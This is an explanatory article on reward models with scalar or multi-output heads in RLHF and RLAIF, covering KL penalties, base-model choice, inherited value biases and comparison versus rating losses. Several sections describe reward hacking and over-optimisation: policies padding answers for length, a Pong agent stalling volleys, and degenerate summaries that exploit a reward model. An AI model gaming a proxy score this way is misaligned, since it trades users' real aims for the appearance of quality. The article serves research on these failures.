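# Reward models with a regression head in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: over-optimisation, length and style

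## What a reward model is and why a policy can exploit it

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response to that prompt, and returns one number, or a few, meant to reflect how good a person would find the response. Developers use these scores to train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model learns from people's judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when some or all of the judgements come from another language model.

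Engineers build a reward model from an existing language model, the base model. They replace its final layer, which predicts words, with a head, a small and usually linear layer that turns the base model's final internal state into the score. People often call this layer a regression head because its output is on a continuous scale.

The reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, so some of its scores are wrong. Wrong scores do more damage here than in most prediction tasks because training moves the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including those that score highest by mistake.

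### Why anyone trains on a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it knowledge and fluency but does not particularly train it to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that had only been pretrained, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other training after pretraining, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

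The first of those later stages is usually instruction tuning, in which developers continue the training on prompts paired with good responses. This still rewards the model for predicting tokens. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the one in the example.

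Nobody has a formula for a good response, so a policy cannot simply be trained on one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any simple function of the robot's sensors will only approximate the task, and a robot that maximises the function will often do something its designers did not want. Summarisation has a rough formula, ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE's choices between pairs of summaries with those of human labellers. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from instruction-tuned models, and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from their better models.

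People who cannot write a formula for the reward can still look at two attempts and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was closer to the goal. A neural network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on that reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

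### One prompt through the pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to language models that summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Most later work follows their sequence of steps.

Suppose an instruction-tuned model is sampled twice on the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Answer A has two sentences: starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, so freeze the loaf or leave it out. Answer B has four paragraphs, a heading, some storage tips and the wrong explanation, that the bread only dries out.

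A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. InstructGPT's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched one labeller's choices perfectly would still disagree with another's on roughly a quarter of pairs.

The reward model then learns from the labels. If it initially scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8, training adjusts its weights so that A's score rises relative to B's, and does the same for tens of thousands of other pairs. Some developers collect ratings instead and train the head to reproduce them. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgements it had seen in training, and 69.6% of the time for labellers it had never seen.

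The policy then trains on the scores. It writes a new answer to the bread question, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads these answers, which saves money. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did. But it also means that nobody is checking for bad answers that score well.

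Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time.

### Measuring drift

One precaution goes into the training step itself. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it was before optimisation, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is the average, over the responses y that the policy writes, of

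log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability of the response under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference policy gives the short bread answer and the long one equally often, and after training the policy gives the long one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the policy had not changed, and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if the policy always gave the long answer. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and the divergence adds up across them, so totals can be far higher. Stiennon and colleagues trained one experimental policy until its divergence reached 250 nats.

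With the penalty subtracted, the policy trains on r(x, y) − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. Suppose the reference policy gives the long and short bread answers equally often, and the reward model scores the long one a point higher. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives the long answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.2 it does so 99% of the time, and with β = 5 only 55%. So the penalty controls how far the policy moves, and the reward model alone determines the direction. If the extra point is a mistake, a higher β makes the policy favour the long answer less strongly but doesn't correct the mistake.

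Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more here because a reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data. The penalty is less widely used than it was, and Lambert notes that many developers switch it off when they train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

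### Ways of optimising against the score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact expression for the resulting KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. The divergence grows slowly. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, n would have to be around 60,000 to reach 10 nats, and reinforcement learning routinely reaches that.

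The reinforcement learning algorithms in common use are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly:

- REINFORCE samples a response and compares its reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses. If the reward is above the baseline, the update makes that response more likely; if it is below, less likely.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used, adds a second network that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. It also clips the updates, so that one batch of responses cannot change the policy too much.
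- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and judges each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. That makes PPO's second network unnecessary and saves memory.

All three receive only the score, not the reason for it. If four paragraphs score higher than two sentences, the update is the same whether the higher score comes from extra information or from the reward model having learned to score headings highly.

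### The gap between the score and the aim

Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is how well a response does what developers and users want. Nobody can compute the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the proxy as faulty whenever it ranks responses differently from the true reward. Every reward model is faulty by that standard, so the practical questions are which responses it ranks differently and whether training leads the policy to produce them.

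A policy often exploits its reward model, and Goodhart's law explains why. The economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A high score is decent evidence of a good response among ordinary responses, but heavy optimisation leads the policy to produce unusual ones, for which that evidence is weak.

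Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by means that do not serve the true aim. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves its reward-model score on new prompts too, but these gains no longer bring its outputs closer to what people wanted.

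Both early papers report this. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Human ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, the policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of complaints and a plea for help that reappeared almost word for word in its summaries of unrelated posts.

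A policy that learns to write longer answers is hard to catch, because length is often a good sign. A longer summary can cover more of the original post, so labellers have a fair reason to choose it. The reward model is trained on thousands of comparisons in which the longer text tends to win, so it learns to give some credit for length itself. Adding sentences is much easier for the policy than being more accurate, so it adds them, including some that give the reader no information.

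Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The policies also learned to write longer summaries, even though the task capped them at 48 tokens. When the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the policy's summaries to the original human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but some of it came from length, and a rising reward curve doesn't separate the two.

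### When the labels come from a model

With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller and is instructed to choose between answers A and B or to rate each one. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. Labels become cheap enough to collect in very large numbers, but the reward model now learns to imitate another model's predictions of what people like. Wang and colleagues warn that it inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. The proxy can go wrong because the labelling model differs from people or because the reward model differs from the labelling model.

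Much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments that isolate the second difference. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those models, and found that the gold reward rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and found that the amount of preference data and the permitted KL divergence jointly limit the gain. This design lets researchers measure the true reward at any point in training, which would be too expensive with human labellers, but it assumes that the gold model is right. If the gold model itself favours long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear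 to improve.

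## Choosing the base model and attaching the head

The choice of base model matters because its skills carry over into the reward model's scores, along with some preferences that nobody chose.

### From the last token to a score

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. In Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix of about 525 million entries, with one row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

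Developers throw this matrix away. They feed the model the prompt and the response together, take the final-layer state at the last token (usually a marker for the end of the response) and multiply it by a vector of learned weights:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the 4,096-number state for response y to prompt x, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a constant. Models of this kind compute each state only from the tokens up to that point, so only the last state depends on the whole response. Lambert calls this the most common design.

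A scalar head of this size has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and the constant), about one in every two million in the model. It can only compute a weighted sum of features that the base model already computes. For the question about stale bread, if no weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers separates a right explanation from a wrong one, no choice of w can reward the right one. But if some weighted sum tracks the number of paragraphs, w can come to reward long answers after very little training. Developers normally train the base model's weights together with the head, so the features can change, but they start out as the base model's.

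A multi-output head replaces the vector w with a matrix that has one column per output. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which makes 20,480 parameters at a width of 4,096. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer takes a weighted sum of the five outputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tried weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. Once those weights are fixed, the five columns combine into a single vector of 4,096 numbers, and the head works like a scalar one. The extra outputs matter only during training, when they push the model to represent verbosity separately from helpfulness.

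Some reward models for mathematics produce scores at more than the last token. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. An early outcome reward model had a head with just two parameters, a gain and a bias, applied to the language model's ordinary next-token scores.

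### Raw pretrained or instruction-tuned

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* attached its five-output head to the raw pretrained Llama 3 70B. The resulting model scored 88.8 on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is roughly the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50. Later that year, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported, without giving figures, that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B was a better starting point than both its raw version and NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model.

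Two studies from 2025 trained reward models from several descendants of the raw Llama 3.1 8B, including versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published after successive stages of training. Ahrabian and colleagues used datasets of at most about 10,000 response pairs and tested the reward models on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used about 350,000 pairs and a harder test with 1,865 prompts. On most of these prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

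| Base model | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw pretrained | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after further training on preference pairs | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The raw model comes last in both columns. Malik and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B scored lower raw (68.2) than instruction-tuned (73.3). In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the raw Llama was good at telling a bad chat answer from a good one (93.9%), but close to chance at telling a good answer from a great one (53.7%) and weak on safety (64.7%). Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the last two figures to 68.2% and 84.6%. The researchers attribute this to instruction-tuning data that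 cover safety and difficult conversations.

The two studies got different results for the stages after instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues saw scores fall by 3 to 5%, while Malik and colleagues saw almost no change overall. The amount of preference data may explain the difference, since 350,000 pairs can make up for more of what a base model lacks than 10,000 can. Both found that the Tülu reward models got slightly worse on safety after the first stage. Developers choosing between published stages therefore have little reason to assume that the most heavily trained one is the best starting point.

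The model family matters about as much as the stage. In December 2024 more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench's leaderboard were Llama 3 derivatives. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and in each size group the best one beat the Llama by between 3 and 14%. Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 did so consistently. A base model's skills also carry over to the reward model. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on mathematics, against 69.9% for the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger. A base model's results on ordinary benchmarks therefore help to predict how good a reward model it will make. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted a regression to four such results and the parameter count, and its average error was 3.2%.

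### Size, and the match with the policy

A larger base model helps, but less than the extra compute would suggest. With the same training data, Malik and colleagues' reward model scored 72.8 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 76.1 on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also reports that reward models with a scalar head improved only marginally up to 70 billion parameters. Training made a bigger difference at a fixed size. Of the two reward models on Malik and colleagues' leaderboard that Skywork made from Llama 3.1 8B, the older scored 73.1 and the newer, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1, the highest of all. Size also affects how far a policy can optimise against the score before over-optimisation sets in, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure.

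A high benchmark score can also mislead a developer about which base model to use. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B, with each of 17 of their reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine downstream tasks. Nine reward models from the Tülu lineage scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, and all raised the average to about 60. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, between 69.4 and 72.9, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The gap remained when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, where the policy's weights stay fixed, the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17.

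Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model and apply it to a base model from the policy's own lineage. They tested only one policy, and it is unclear why a mismatch in lineage hurts. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) is consistent with their advice. Its experiments paired several starting policies with publicly available reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest true gain differed from policy to policy.

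### Values inherited from the base model

The base model also affects which values a reward model favours. An earlier study had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one made from Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one made from Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how general this is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

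One study compared how ten leading open reward models, four made from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3, ranked the same one-word answers. Each model scored 263 words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two broad dimensions of human values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

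As answers to the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect values rather than, for example, how common the words are. The effect was of medium size (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart). The groups differed in degree, since communion words outnumbered agency words in the top ten answers of both. When the researchers scored every token that the two vocabularies share, the Gemma-based models' top ten contained an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

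A second dictionary, covering five moral foundations, gave weaker evidence. On questions asking for the best thing, the Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, while the Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the preference for care words clearly reversed on questions asking for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

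Christian and colleagues then looked for the source in the language models themselves. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned probabilities to the dictionary's nouns that showed the same split, and so did their raw pretrained versions. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is, up to a constant, proportional to log(p₂/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. To stop tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating, they weighted this by the average probability:

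½ (p₁ + p₂) × (log p₂ − log p₁)

To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and all ten ranked at the top of the measure's list. They then applied the measure to all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama, and the gap tended to grow with the size of either model.

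Training on preference data can reduce this difference without removing it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and held steady from about a third of the way through training. They repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The number of pairs mattered much more than their source, and it took roughly 100,000 to close most of the gap. Qwen 2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion more than Gemma did, still differed from the Llama-based model at 106,000 pairs.

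Two older reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap. Their developers had retained the word-predicting layer and trained the models to preserve their ability to write. This may have preserved the bias too, so the two models are weak evidence of how much data an ordinary head needs.

These numbers matter for human-labelled datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 40,000, both well short of 100,000. AI feedback makes it cheap to label more than that.

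Nearly all of this evidence concerns one-word answers, which policies rarely give, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers optimised for high reward. Christian and colleagues showed that the score differs with the base model, but they trained no policies, so it is only an inference that policies trained on those scores would differ in the same way.

### Heads compared with written judgements

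A developer can also keep the base model's word-predicting layer and have the model write its judgement, which makes it a generative reward model. The simplest kind reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B". More elaborate ones, such as DeepSeek-GRM, write a critique and then a score, and can average the scores from many critiques of the same response.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of accuracy and compute in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They trained reward models with a head on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and used reinforcement learning, following DeepSeek-GRM's approach, to train reward models that write critiques. They tested both kinds on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model notices subtle errors regardless of style, and JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

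| Best result of each kind | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 82.4 | 73.7 |
| One critique, then a score | 84.2 | 75.1 |
| Average of 32 critiques | 85.5 | 78.6 |

A reward model with a head needs one pass through the model, which takes about as much compute as generating one token. A critique runs to hundreds of tokens, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 100 times as much compute. Averaging 32 critiques multiplies that by 32. They judged this much less practical for reinforcement learning and trained policies only with reward models that have a head.

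The results behind these averages differed by domain. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the best model with a head scored 86.2 and its critique-writing counterpart scored 77.2. The critique model did better on mathematics, with 91.9 against 82.4, and on code, with 74.7 against 66.8. The base models may explain part of this. The critique method had failed on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so Wang and colleagues switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length before answering.

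Results from 2026 show a similar division. Most of the top reward models on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of long answers, have a head, but on its mathematical reasoning questions generative models exceed 90% while most of those with a head stay around 70%. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scalar reward models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Small heads have also caught up with large ones. A comparison in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines the two kinds, lists Skywork-Reward-V2 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 at 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues' best heads reached with 70 billion parameters. Lambert's textbook describes generative judges as generally behind on reward-model tests. That still holds for chat and long answers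 at small sizes, but no longer for mathematics and code, or when the developer can generate many critiques per response.

A reward model has to do more than rank pairs correctly, because training a policy requires a score for each response. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data and the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. The generative one ranked responses much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train policies.

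They blame the way developers score responses with a generative reward model, which is to take the probability that it assigns to "A" over "B". After the model has written an argument for one side, that probability tends to move close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response earns nearly the same reward as a far better one. The probability also reflects the model's confidence, which can be high when the judgement is wrong.

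Their remedy drops the probability. The policy writes a group of responses, the reward model compares them in pairs, and each response earns a reward in proportion to its number of wins. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, this raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3%. The computation required rises with the number of comparisons. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, each needing at least one written judgement, whereas a reward model with a head would need eight passes.

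## Training the head on comparisons or on ratings

A new head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Developers train it either on comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss, or on ratings of single responses, with a regression loss. A regression loss penalises errors in the predicted rating. Both methods can produce a reward model that ranks responses well, but the scores mean different things, so developers can use them in different ways.

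### The Bradley–Terry loss

Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, which must be positive, and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A reward model's score can be negative, so, as Lambert sets out, reward modelling writes the strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

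P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the short answer about stale bread 1.2 and the long one 0.4. The strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the short answer is 3.32/4.81, or 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller preferred the short answer and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they preferred the long one.

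Each training step widens the score gap in favour of the chosen response. The gradient on the gap is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose the short answer and 0.69 if the labeller chose the long one. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points, the gradient is only 0.05, so the model learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

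Disagreement between labellers limits how far apart the scores for a pair should be. If 73% of labellers prefer the short answer, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99. If all of them prefer it, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. A dataset with one verdict per pair makes every pair look unanimous, so training for a long time can push the scores far apart. Wang and colleagues found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that more than one pass over their pairs led to overfitting, and their best model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

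The sigmoid is a modelling choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it from a more general model by assuming that the quality difference a labeller perceives follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on the difference in scores. Other distributions would give other losses. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the default for preference pairs.

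### Scores with no common zero

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Add 10 to both bread answers and they score 11.2 and 10.4, which still gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. The same holds for any function c(x) of the prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore the same for r and r + c, so a reward model may add 10 to the score of every answer about bread and subtract 3 from that of every answer about tax. The head's constant, b, also cancels, so this loss never changes it. As Wang and colleagues note in *HelpSteer2*, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. In the −33.5 to 2.7 range above, a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

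The offset c(x) doesn't affect some uses of the score. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, and GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, so c(x) cancels in both. But *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO's policy update changes when c(x) does, even though no comparison has changed. In practice, PPO's second network can learn to predict the offset, but any error in its prediction goes into the update.

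The offset matters most when developers use a reward model to pick training data, for example by keeping the best 30% of a pool that covers hundreds of prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave this task to six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. The pool held 1,512 responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73. The six models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, so the models trained on pairs also did well.

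The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of a dozen other responses to the same prompt, which removes much of the offset without changing the rankings within a prompt. All six models then chose worse, with the ones trained on pairs losing between 0.15 and 0.33 points and the ones trained on ratings between 0.07 and 0.15. So the offsets of the pair-trained models carried useful information about which prompts had good answers, although nothing in the loss requires it. This is probably because the network computes the offset from the same features it uses to judge quality. The offsets are still a weak basis for a fixed cut-off. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses on half of these prompts kept between 46% and 60% on another dataset.

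Labellers could also fix the zero point of the scores by comparing answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. Its own reason for using such pairs is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label consistently.

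### Using the strength of a preference

A plain comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair and marked the winner as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues coded the three strengths as 1, 2 and 3, with opposite signs for the two responses, then averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three verdicts were more than two points apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between labellers, measured by a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, though much of that rise follows automatically from discarding verdicts that disagreed.

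Two variants of the loss use the strength m. The margin version, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, puts it inside the sigmoid, and the scaled version, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the whole loss by it:

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here are the losses for a pair whose winner was much better (m = 3):

| How the model scored the pair | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
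|---|---|---|---|
| Winner ahead by 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Winner ahead by 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Winner behind by 1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| Winner behind by 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin version penalises a correct ranking heavily if the gap is too small, because it treats the labellers' three steps as distances on the reward model's scale, though the two scales may not match. The scaled version has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. It penalises bad mistakes more and correct rankings less. Wang and colleagues also expect it to cope better with labelling errors, since people make more errors on slight preferences, which get the least weight.

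### Predicting five ratings

Comparisons do not record why one response won. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried that a reward model would fill this gap with whatever pattern fits, such as a preference for length. They asked about 200 contractors to rate responses from 0 to 4 on five scales:

- helpfulness, the overall judgement
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
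- coherence, meaning consistency and clarity
- complexity, meaning how much expertise it would take to write the response
- verbosity, meaning how much detail it includes

The dataset has 37,120 rated responses, up to four per prompt, all from one 43-billion-parameter model. One person rated each response without reference to the others. This scales better than comparing every pair, because four responses need four ratings but six comparisons.

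Wang and colleagues changed the procedure for *HelpSteer2*. They took two responses to each prompt, each from a different source, and had at least three people rate both in succession. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the responses. The final rating is the average of the scores from the three raters who agreed most. The team discarded about half of all annotations, which left 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

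A multi-output head trains on these ratings with squared error, added up over the five scales:

loss = (ŝ₁ − s₁)² + … + (ŝ₅ − s₅)²

where s is a rating and ŝ the head's prediction. Suppose people rate the short bread answer 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, and the head predicts 2.5, 3.5, 4, 1 and 2. The loss is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The error on verbosity costs more than the other four together, because the loss has no notion that some scales matter more.

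This loss does fix the zero point. If people rate two responses 3 and 1 and the model predicts 4 and 2, the gap is exactly right, but the squared error is still 1 for each response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss for a group of responses into the squared difference between the average prediction and the average rating, and the variance of the errors within the group. Only the first term depends on c(x).

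They tested what the first term, for average ratings, contributes by training small reward models on HelpSteer's groups of four responses with the full loss, with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and without the average term. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the average term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but when the models selected 30% of responses across prompts, the full-loss model's selection was rated 0.12 points higher. With models trained on HelpSteer2's pairs, the full regression loss beat Bradley–Terry by 0.18 points at this kind of selection. They have not shown that better selection improves a policy. In a preliminary run, they fine-tuned models on data chosen with and without the prompts' offsets and found no difference.

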